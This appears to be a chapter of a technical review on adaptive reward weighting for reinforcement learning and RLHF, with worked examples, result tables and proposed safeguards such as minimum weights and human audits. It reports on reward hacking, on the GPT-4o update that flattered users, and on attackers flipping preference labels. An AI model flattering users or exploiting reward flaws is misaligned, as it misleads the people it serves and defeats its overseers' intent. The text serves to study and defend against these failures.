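A model usually learns some rewards sooner than others. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAW* that once a model has mastered a reward, the remaining differences in its scores are mostly noise. They weight each reward in proportion to its *coefficient of variation*, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. For a pass-or-fail check with pass rate p, the coefficient is √[(1 − p)/p]. A format check that 90 per cent of answers pass has a coefficient of 0.33, and a correctness check that half of them pass has a coefficient of 1, so their weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

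He and colleagues found that SAW raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1 percentage points in their tool-use tests. They averaged four evaluations of each model but don't report repeated training runs, so gains this small may be due to chance. SAW added less than 3 per cent to training time, so trying it takes little extra compute.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, set a target for each reward instead. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to decide which of two answers is better after writing out a discussion between several imaginary judges. Four rewards covered the verdict, the quality of the discussion, whether holding a discussion was worthwhile, and the format. Their rule, AdaReward, updates the weights every five training steps:

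1. It calculates the gap δ between the reward's target and its average in the current batch.
2. It proposes a new weight, w(1 + 0.5δ) if the reward is below its target or w(1 + 0.1δ) if it is not.
3. It limits the proposal to between 3 and 10 for the verdict reward and between 1 and 4 for the others.
4. It sets the weight to 30 per cent of the old value plus 70 per cent of the proposal.

The verdict reward starts with a weight of 5 and has a target of 0.95. If its average is 0.65, the gap is 0.3, the proposed weight is 5.75 and the new weight is 5.53. If the average stayed at 0.65, the weight would nearly reach its limit of 10 after about 35 training steps.

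Weights fall far more slowly than they rise. The format reward has a target of 0.99, so even perfect scores exceed it by only 0.01, and each update lowers the weight by 0.07 per cent. Halving the weight would take nearly 5,000 steps. The rule therefore reduces the format reward's influence mainly by raising the other weights.

Qian and colleagues tested the resulting judges on two benchmarks:

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
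|---|---|---|
| Imitating example discussions only | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 91.3% | 87.5% |
| The same, without the discussion reward | 88.2% | 84.7% |
| The same, without the efficiency reward | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| The same, without the format reward | 89.0% | 85.6% |

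Adaptive weights added 1.6 to 2.6 points. Removing any one of the last three rewards left the model worse on RewardBench than before reinforcement learning. The rewards may depend on one another, but Qian and colleagues don't report how much results vary across training runs, so chance could also explain some of the differences. They also didn't try training with the weights fixed at their final learned values. Since the verdict reward's weight can double early in training, starting it near 10 might have worked just as well.

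### Unlearned and useful rewards

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, present a rule that appears to measure usefulness. If gᵢ is the policy gradient for reward i, its influence is

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

The program multiplies each weight by an amount that grows exponentially with Iᵢ, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A reward gains weight if it has a large gradient or if following it also improves the other rewards.

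They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rules that scored accuracy, brevity and clarity. With equal fixed weights under GRPO, the best trade-offs averaged 83.0 per cent accuracy and 861 tokens, compared with 83.6 per cent and 650 tokens with learned weights. The model learned brevity quickly, and the weight on it fell from a third to about 0.2.

Lu and colleagues also propose a simpler rule for designers who already know which weights they want. The rule keeps those weights but multiplies the whole reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, depending on whether the latest model offers a better trade-off on a separate set of questions. This number is the same for every answer, so GRPO's standardisation should cancel it, and the results with GRPO were mixed.

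He and colleagues describe widely spread rewards as "informative". Lu and colleagues say their gradient rule measures each objective's contribution to overall performance, which in that rule is the sum of the same rewards. Neither method checks whether the rewards improve an independent measure, such as people's judgements of the finished answers. BiPaRS and HEPO make that kind of check by comparing the effect of feedback with the task reward.

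The two approaches can disagree about the same reward:

| Reward | Weighting by what is not yet learned | Weighting by effect on an independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Useful but hard to learn | Raises the weight | Raises the weight once the benefit is measurable |
| Useful and already learned | Lowers the weight | May keep the weight if the model would otherwise relapse |
| Random | Keeps or raises the weight | Moves the weight towards zero on average |
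| Consistently wrong | Raises the weight while the model fails to comply | Lowers the weight |

The last case could arise with a length limit. If correct answers to hard problems need more than 4,000 tokens, the length reward stays below its target. AdaReward would then keep raising that reward's weight until it reached the maximum allowed, which would push the model to give short answers instead of correct ones.

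### Noise that looks like slow learning

Suppose a careless rater approves of half the answers at random. Under AdaReward with a target of 0.85, the gap between the target and the average approval is always 0.35, because nothing the model does can change the average. A weight of 2 would rise to 3.9 within about 30 steps and stay near 4, and only that limit would keep it from rising further.

SAW would also give the random approvals more weight as the model improved. If half the answers are correct at first, the correctness check and the random approvals each have a coefficient of 1 and a weight of 0.5. Once 90 per cent are correct, the approvals have a weight of 0.75. Lu and colleagues' rule has a similar weakness, because a random reward's influence is positive on average. This happens because the squared length of the reward's estimated gradient has a positive average, even though the gradient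 itself averages zero.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the reward with the widest spread was mostly noise. An agent chose among 50 actions, and three rewards measured the quality of each action with random errors whose standard deviations were 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO followed the noisiest reward and learned slowly. Standardising each reward separately worked better, but it would also give a completely random reward as much influence as an accurate one.

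A designer can separate noise from real differences by having the rater score some answers twice. If the errors are independent, the covariance between the two sets of scores estimates the variance of the real differences. If the scores have a variance of 25 but the covariance is 1, only 4 per cent of the variance is repeatable, and SAW should use a standard deviation of 1 instead of 5. As with estimates of a trainer's C, this check would miss mistakes that the rater makes both times.

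### Targets from an independent measure

A target can also come from outside the reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a version of a method that Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combinations of several rule-based rewards:

1. The designer trains a model to maximise the reward and plots its score against that of a trusted evaluator.
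2. The designer finds the *proxy point*, the level of reward beyond which the trusted score stops improving.
3. A second training run uses a Lagrange multiplier to bring the reward up to that level but not beyond it.

A proxy point is the level at which more reward stops being useful. Finding it takes at least one additional training run, and the 2025 version repeats the process several times and keeps the most cautious result. AdaReward also pushes each reward towards a target, but Qian and colleagues chose their targets without this kind of test. Combinations of rewards are harder to test because raising one reward can also raise another, so levels that are safe separately may not be safe together.

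*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses a constrained set-up, in which the designer instead sets a minimum for each secondary reward and maximises the main one. The minimums prevent training from neglecting a reward, but they do not stop the model from exploiting one.

The reward model's score cannot serve as the trusted measure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this score is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that strong optimisation can then lead the model being trained to systematically exploit small errors in the score.

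### Weights on individual tokens

A reward model normally gives one score for a whole answer, so it is hard to tell which words contributed to it. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, divide the score among the tokens using SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Suppose an answer scores 6 and SHAP gives one token 30 per cent of the credit. With a weight of 0.6 on SHAP and 0.4 on the original reward, that token receives 0.6 × 0.3 × 6, or 1.08. The last token receives 0.4 × 6, or 2.4, in addition to its SHAP share. The answer's total reward is still 6, so the weights affect only when the model receives it.

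*Bayesian optimisation* chooses the weights. The program tries five spread-out settings, fits a statistical model to the results and uses it to pick the next setting, balancing promising values against untested ones. Koo and colleagues ran 25 trials of 80 training samples each, and scored every trial by the average reward on separate questions. They then trained a model with the best weights. GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the model from before reinforcement learning:

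| Reward | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| One score at the end | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| SHAP alone | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| SHAP with optimised weights | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| SHAP and LIME with optimised weights | 56.3% | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention with optimised weights | 51.0% | 59.6% |

The reward model's attention gives a third estimate of each token's contribution. Adding it lowered both win rates, perhaps because 25 short trials were too few to tune another weight. The search used the reward model to score the trials, so it could find weights that helped the language model learn that reward faster, but it could not detect a fault in the reward itself.

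### Costs for large models

Bayesian optimisation could measure usefulness if people, rather than the reward model, scored each trial. It needs only one score per trial, but human scores are expensive. With the error limits used earlier for sample sizes, distinguishing a 55 per cent win rate from an even split would take about 780 comparisons per trial, or nearly 20,000 for a search with 25 trials.

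Comparing gradients needs no human judgements during training if the designer has a trusted automatic check, but it takes more computation. With two rewards, He and colleagues found that Lu and colleagues' rule made each training step 159 to 189 per cent longer. The rule would test whether a reward is useful if it replaced the sum of gradients with the gradient of a trusted check, as in Du and colleagues' cosine rule, and it would need a similar amount of computation. Lu and colleagues reduce the computation by using gradients from only the middle layers of the network.

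Researchers have also used two-level methods to weight language-model training data by its effect on a separate validation set. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) does this for a model with 1 billion parameters, and *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) weights the datasets that train a reward model. The second use is particularly relevant to human feedback because a reward model trained on several groups of raters gives a single score that doesn't show which group influenced it. The designer therefore has to down-weight an unreliable group before or during the reward model's training.

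Some of these methods need a second set of model parameters, including HEPO, which uses it for its reference policy, and the method in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser's records. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, and training a second policy of the same size takes another 112. Many developers already keep a frozen copy of the original model to stop the trained one from drifting too far, but that copy takes only about 14 gigabytes because it isn't trained.

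*Low-rank adaptation* could greatly reduce the memory needed for a second policy. It freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to its layers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, matrices of rank 8 contain about 66,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full layer. Two policies could share one frozen model, each with its own small matrices. HEPO would still need twice as much computation for updates. Lee and colleagues tested it only on robots.

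### Feedback from people and from automated judges

Very little of this evidence concerns feedback that people gave directly:

| Study | Rewards used in training | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Ichihara and colleagues (translation) | Automatic accuracy and readability scores | GPT-4o-mini |
| Liu and colleagues | Automatic checks | Automatic checks |
| He and colleagues | Automatic checks, or marks from a Gemini model | Automatic checks, or the same Gemini model |
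| Lu and colleagues | Automatic checks | The same checks |
| Koo and colleagues | Reward models trained on preferences | The reward models and GPT-4 Turbo |
| Qian and colleagues | Rules that compare verdicts with people's votes | Benchmarks with known answers |

None of these studies had people giving feedback during training. Qian and colleagues come closest, because they used votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. But they kept only about 8,500 of 20,000 comparisons, discarding those in which a panel of language models disagreed with the human vote. This probably removed many careless votes, along with some correct votes that the panel misjudged. AdaReward therefore worked with unusually clean labels, so the results don't show how it would handle an unreliable rater.

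## Trusting poor guidance and discarding good guidance

An unreliable rater can cause a weighting rule to leave too much weight on guidance that harms the agent, or to take weight away from guidance that was correct. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because a rule that quickly drops suspicious feedback also drops correct feedback that looks suspicious.

### Rewards for partly following instructions

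A person can check a written instruction before training, but to turn it into a reward, a model has to judge whether the agent's behaviour matches the text, and it can be wrong even when the instruction is right. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) tested such rewards in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The instructions came from game forums and described a route step by step, such as climbing down a ladder, jumping to a rope, fetching a key and returning to the door.

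One of their reward models was a network that they trained on 5,000 labelled clips of the game. To study partial matches separately from the network's other faults, they also wrote a program that compared the agent's behaviour with the intended route. The program used one of three rules:

- Full matches: 1 point for behaviour that matches an instruction completely, with the instructions followed in order.
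- Partial matches: the same, plus 0.5 points for behaviour that matches only part of an instruction.
- Any order: the same as for partial matches, but the agent can follow the instructions out of order.

Some agents also received an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

| Training | Area under learning curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | All failed | 0% |
| Full matches | 0.287 | 100% |
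| Exploration bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus and full matches | 0.608 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus and partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Exploration bonus and any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Exploration bonus and trained network | 0.069 | 16.7% |

With accurate instruction rewards, the agent solved rooms that it could not solve with the game reward alone. But the rewards added little once the agent had an exploration bonus, since the difference between 0.608 and 0.550 is smaller than the spread across runs. Huang and colleagues argue that such rewards seemed successful in earlier work partly because they were compared with weak alternatives.

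Rewarding partial matches harmed the agent's learning. In the room with the key, the agent that could follow instructions in any order kept collecting the reward for walking left to the door, although it couldn't open the door without the key. According to Huang and colleagues' analysis, how strongly the agent is drawn towards successful behaviour depends on how much more that behaviour earns than partly matched behaviour. If success earns 1 point and a partial match earns 0.5, the difference is half what it would be if partial matches earned nothing. The agent should still learn the right route eventually, but many runs ended before it did.

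Even correct instructions can make an agent miss a better solution. The agent with only the exploration bonus found a shortcut, jumping off a cliff instead of climbing down the ladder. A reward for using the ladder discourages agents from finding this shortcut. In the easiest room, however, agents with instruction rewards learned faster than the others. Instructions that skipped intermediate steps did no significant harm, but those that omitted all the actions slowed learning.

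The instruction reward had the same fixed weight as the game reward, so this was naive shaping. The results don't show whether a lower or learned weight would have prevented the damage.

### False positives from vision-language models

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, extended this work to *vision-language models*, which represent images and text as lists of numbers. A common reward is the cosine of the angle between the list for the agent's behaviour and the list for the instruction, treated as vectors. The researchers took matching pairs of recordings and instructions and altered them by reversing the recording, adding "do not" to the instruction, swapping two steps or cutting one out. The altered pairs no longer matched, but their scores stayed high. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

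They then trained agents with these rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, the navigation task Minigrid, and the survival game Crafter. Averaged over all three, agents using one reward model scored 49 per cent lower than agents that had only an exploration bonus, and agents using another scored 41 per cent lower.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues started with a perfect detector of completed steps and added errors. Removing some correct rewards lowered the final score less than adding one-off rewards of 0.1 in the wrong places. The comparison is uneven, because a given percentage of the map contains many more places than the same percentage of the completed steps. Still, the result agrees with Rad and colleagues' finding that false positives harmed a language model more than false negatives did. Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If the reward estimates how good a state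 is, overestimates raise the upper limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy, while underestimates leave that limit unchanged.

Their remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), works in three steps:

1. It uses a set of correct matches to choose a score threshold that most of them pass.
2. It pays a reward once when the agent's score passes the threshold, instead of paying repeatedly for partial similarity.
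3. It subtracts the share of time steps on which that instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of training.

If "climb the ladder" passes on 70 per cent of steps, its reward falls from 1 to 0.3. The reward for an instruction that passes on 2 per cent of steps falls only to 0.98.

BiMI raised the average score by 67 per cent with one reward model and 22 per cent with the other. These percentages are relative to the uncorrected rewards, and most of the gain came from Minigrid. The scores for the first reward model, Pixl2R, also allow a comparison with the exploration bonus:

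| Training | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI alone did worse than the exploration bonus in every game. Combining the two raised the score by about half in Montezuma's Revenge and made little difference in Minigrid. In Crafter, the combination scored 44 per cent below the bonus alone, so giving the instruction reward a weight of zero would have worked better there.

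BiMI reduces the reward for an instruction according to how often it appears to succeed, without checking its effect on the task reward. In Crafter, a version that gave the reward once but did not subtract the frequency scored 10.7, compared with 8.0 for full BiMI. This may be because a survival game requires some actions repeatedly, so correct instructions pass the threshold often and lose value. If so, subtracting the frequency, which was meant to prevent too much trust, also discarded good guidance.

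### Choosing an instruction for each stage

An instruction can be useful at one stage of a task and distracting at another. In *Select-to-Act*, Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) split a set of instructions into sentences and trained a *selector* to pick one every 10 steps. A second policy then chose the agent's moves based on the current state and the selected sentence. This is similar to giving one sentence a weight of 1 and the rest 0, then revising these weights as the situation changes.

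The method was tested on Read to Fight Monsters, a grid game in which the agent has to use information from a document that changes between games. In the versions with natural language and shuffled sentences, the method won 79 per cent of games against one monster and 29 per cent against two. Reader, an earlier method that processes all the sentences together, won 63 and 24 per cent. The one-monster result is uncertain because win rates varied by about 15 to 18 points across five runs.

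The selector's reward is the predicted task reward over the next 10 steps, plus 0.01 times an alignment score. This score is the cosine similarity between the chosen sentence and the states the agent then visits, so it could have the same faults as the vision-language rewards. However, its weight is small, and it isn't part of the reward for the policy that chooses the moves. The win rate fell both when Zhang and colleagues increased the weight and when they removed the score.

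The method assumes that every sentence is useful. The selector must always choose one, and the experiments did not include false instructions. Because the selector learns partly from predicted task rewards, it might learn to avoid a false sentence if a better one were available. Adding an empty sentence to the set would let it ignore the instructions when none of them help.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

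On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. The company started withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The update combined the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably contributed because they can favour agreeable answers. Without a published test that removes only the ratings reward, outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem that reward caused.

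Changes that pass testing separately can fail together. Suppose an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main reward. One change, adding user ratings, favours the flattering answer by 0.6 points, and a second change favours it by 0.5. The honest answer still wins by 0.4 points with only the first change, or by 0.5 with only the second. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.1, even though the weight on the main reward hasn't changed.

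OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users. Such trials partly rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal as the new reward. If people approve of flattery in training data, they will probably approve of it in a trial too, so the trial was not an independent check.

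In an earlier statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret following flattering advice. But users who never discover the advice was bad may stay satisfied, and problems take longer to show up in long-term ratings.

### Deliberately falsified feedback

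A saboteur can choose to falsify the labels that will have the greatest effect, unlike users who press thumbs-up for flattery, who are not trying to damage the model. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an attacker who sees each true preference before deciding whether to reverse it, and can reverse at most C of them. In each episode, a person compares the agent's behaviour with one fixed example and gives a single label, so the agent cannot correct a false label by repeating the question and taking the majority answer.

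Their method describes the difference between the two behaviours as a list of features and estimates how much each feature matters to people. A false label does the most damage when it concerns features about which the method has little evidence. The method therefore calculates an uncertainty score, u, for each comparison and gives the comparison a weight of

w = min(1, χ/u)

where χ is a limit that the designer sets in advance. If χ is 0.1, a comparison with an uncertainty of 0.05 keeps its full weight, but one with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.2. The product of w and u never exceeds χ, which caps the influence of any single false label. The program also sets the weight before it receives the label, so the attacker cannot raise the weight by changing the label.

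Ni and Lai judge a policy by its average return in the worst fraction α of episodes, because an ordinary average can hide rare disasters. Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and smaller terms, their upper bound on regret is

(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα)

where K is the number of episodes, d is the number of features, and κ measures how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward. If only the worst fifth of episodes count instead of all of them, the part of the bound due to false labels grows fivefold, while the rest grows by a factor of about 2.2.

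In a small simulated task, attackers reversed 20 of 6,000 labels in four ways. The method's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for the same number of false labels but weighted all comparisons equally. When the agent also had to learn the effects of its actions, average regret was 3,559 to 3,630 for the method and 5,943 to 6,026 for the equally weighted version.

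Ni and Lai also tested a method that assumed all the labels were honest. It sometimes had lower regret than the robust methods over 6,000 episodes, because its range of plausible rewards was narrower. But with 80 reversed labels, in every trial the range failed at some point to contain the true reward. The robust method's guarantee can therefore come with higher regret, and it holds only if the designer's upper limit on the number of false labels is correct.

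*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also addresses corrupted preferences, in a technique that trains language models without a separate reward model. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) addresses them in groups of agents that learn from stored data.

Ni and Lai's method weights each comparison by how unfamiliar it is, not by whether its label is right. The first honest warnings about a rare hazard are also unfamiliar, so the method can give them little weight until it has processed more comparisons like them.

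### When correct feedback lowers the score

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. The fast route allows 10 deliveries but has 3 dangerous crossings, and the slow route allows 8 deliveries and has none. People deduct 1 point for each dangerous crossing. If the deduction has weight w, the fast route scores 10 − 3w and the slow route scores 8, so the robot should take the slow route only if w is above two thirds.

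If the performance measure counts only deliveries, the deduction looks harmful. A with-and-without test would show two fewer deliveries per trip with the deduction, and a meta-gradient would lower its weight. The table uses the method from the earlier two-action example, starting from even odds, with a step size of 1 for both the policy and the weight.

| Round | Weight after the round | Reward for the fast route | Reward for the slow route |
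|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 8.1 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 9.2 | 8 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 10.3 | 8 |

After one update, the weight is below two thirds and training favours the fast route. After the third update, the weight is negative and the robot earns a small bonus for every dangerous crossing. If there were another route with 10 deliveries and 6 crossings, it would now earn the most, at 10.6 points.

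The update rule has worked as intended, but the performance measure doesn't account for the danger. BiPaRS learned to override the torque penalty for the same reason. Its ability to reverse feedback helped when a rule was wrong, but here it would turn a correct warning into an incentive for the dangerous behavior.

Reference-policy methods respond differently to this example. EIPO's reference policy learns from deliveries alone and makes 10, so α rises as long as the main policy makes only 8. Once α passes 0.5, the deduction's weight falls below two thirds and the robot switches to the fast route. HEPO's reference policy learns only from the deductions, so it avoids the crossings and makes at most 8 deliveries. The main policy can match that on the slow route, so the deduction keeps its full weight. The tendency that leads HEPO to keep a bad human reward becomes an advantage when the human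 reward is right and the task reward is incomplete.

Even a complete measure can lead to the same mistake if the harm is rare. Suppose each crossing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident as bad as losing 1,000 deliveries. The fast route is then worth only 7 deliveries on average. But there is a 41 per cent chance that 300 trips pass without an accident, and the data would then show 10 deliveries for the fast route and 8 for the slow one.

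If the data contained accidents at their true rate, looking at only the worst fifth of trips, as Ni and Lai do, would make the danger clearer. Over those trips, the fast route would average about −5 and the slow route 8. If no accident has happened yet, people's deductions may be the only evidence of the danger.

### Safeguards for correct feedback

The simplest safeguard is a fixed minimum weight for feedback about safety. In the delivery example, a minimum of 0.5 would be too low to change the robot's choice. The weight would have to stay above two thirds, or above four thirds if each delivery earned 2 points instead of 1. Qian and colleagues' tests of AdaReward don't show what effect its minimum weights had.

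With a hard constraint, the designer doesn't have to choose a weight. The designer sets a limit on crossings, and the program maximises deliveries within that limit, usually by raising a multiplier on crossings whenever the robot exceeds it. The limit needs careful wording, because a robot allowed to average one crossing per trip can take the fast route on one trip in three. The robot can also exceed the limit during training, while the multiplier is still rising. Hu and colleagues' test of a torque constraint measured how much the constraint reduced task reward but not how well it protected the robot.

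Forbidding negative weights is a weaker safeguard. It would prevent the robot from earning a bonus for dangerous crossings, but the robot would still take the fast route if the weight were zero. HEPO performed well without reversing feedback, though reversal might have rescued the two student rewards that had a term with the wrong sign.

The designer can improve the faulty measure by including human judgement, instead of protecting feedback from it. Suppose independent judges consider one dangerous crossing as bad as losing v deliveries. The score becomes deliveries minus v times crossings, which favours the slow route if v is above two thirds. Someone still has to choose a number, but it now has a clear meaning: how many deliveries are worth giving up to avoid one crossing.

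The judges should not be the people who gave the original feedback. For systems in which a learned reward replaces the task reward, Bahrpeyma suggests using human judgements kept separate from training as a standard, along with periodic human audits. These are recommendations, not experimental results. An audit has to be large enough to find rare problems. A judge needs to watch about 300 trips to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing, at least once, a problem that occurs on 1 trip in 100.

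After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. Under that policy, the expert testers' doubts would have counted for more. But the case doesn't show how often such doubts are justified, and the testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem.

A person should also review any component whose weight falls sharply. If the program flags weights that drop below half their starting value, it will flag the deduction for crossings after the second update. By then training already favours the fast route, so the program should restore the last approved weight until the review is done. Independent judges can compare trips from before and after the weight fell, without knowing which are which. If they prefer the earlier trips even though the score has risen since, the measure is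 probably missing something. If they prefer the later trips, reducing the weight was probably right.

A signal can lose influence when other rewards are added, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o, so watching the weights alone is not enough. Tracking each reward's correlation with the advantages would reveal the loss. The published tests of BiPaRS, HEPO and AdaReward all used automatic updates, so they don't show how many mistakes human review would catch.

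Bahrpeyma recommends testing a weighting rule with deliberately misleading feedback, but this shows only whether the rule gives poor feedback too much weight. Designers can also test whether it discounts good feedback by adding a correct warning about a harm that the task reward omits and checking whether the warning keeps its weight. Hu and colleagues' torque experiment came close to such a test.

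### When protected feedback is wrong

A safeguard that preserves correct feedback even when the score counts against it will also preserve mistaken feedback. If the city installs traffic lights that make the crossings safe, a minimum weight above two thirds will reduce deliveries by two per trip for no benefit. In Montezuma's Revenge, protecting the instruction to use the ladder could have kept the agent from finding the shortcut over the cliff. A protected component is also an attractive target for a saboteur, because the weighting rule can no longer remove its influence.

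Whether protection is worthwhile depends on how likely the warning is to be right and how serious the harm would be. Suppose the warning is right with probability q, and each crossing then does as much harm as losing h deliveries. The fast route gains 2 deliveries but has an expected cost of 3qh, so the slow route is better if

q > 2/(3h)

If h is 1, the warning needs a more than 67 per cent chance of being right to justify the slow route. If h is 10, a 7 per cent chance is enough. If h is 0.5, the slow route is not worth taking even if the warning is certainly right. Protection therefore makes sense for warnings of serious harm, including some that are probably mistaken, but not for mild preferences.

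This is a reason to protect only a few narrowly defined components and to set a date for re-examining each one. Protecting every component would bring back naive shaping. The designer can still lower a protected weight, but should do so because of evidence about the danger itself, such as an inspection of the crossings, and not because deliveries have fallen.
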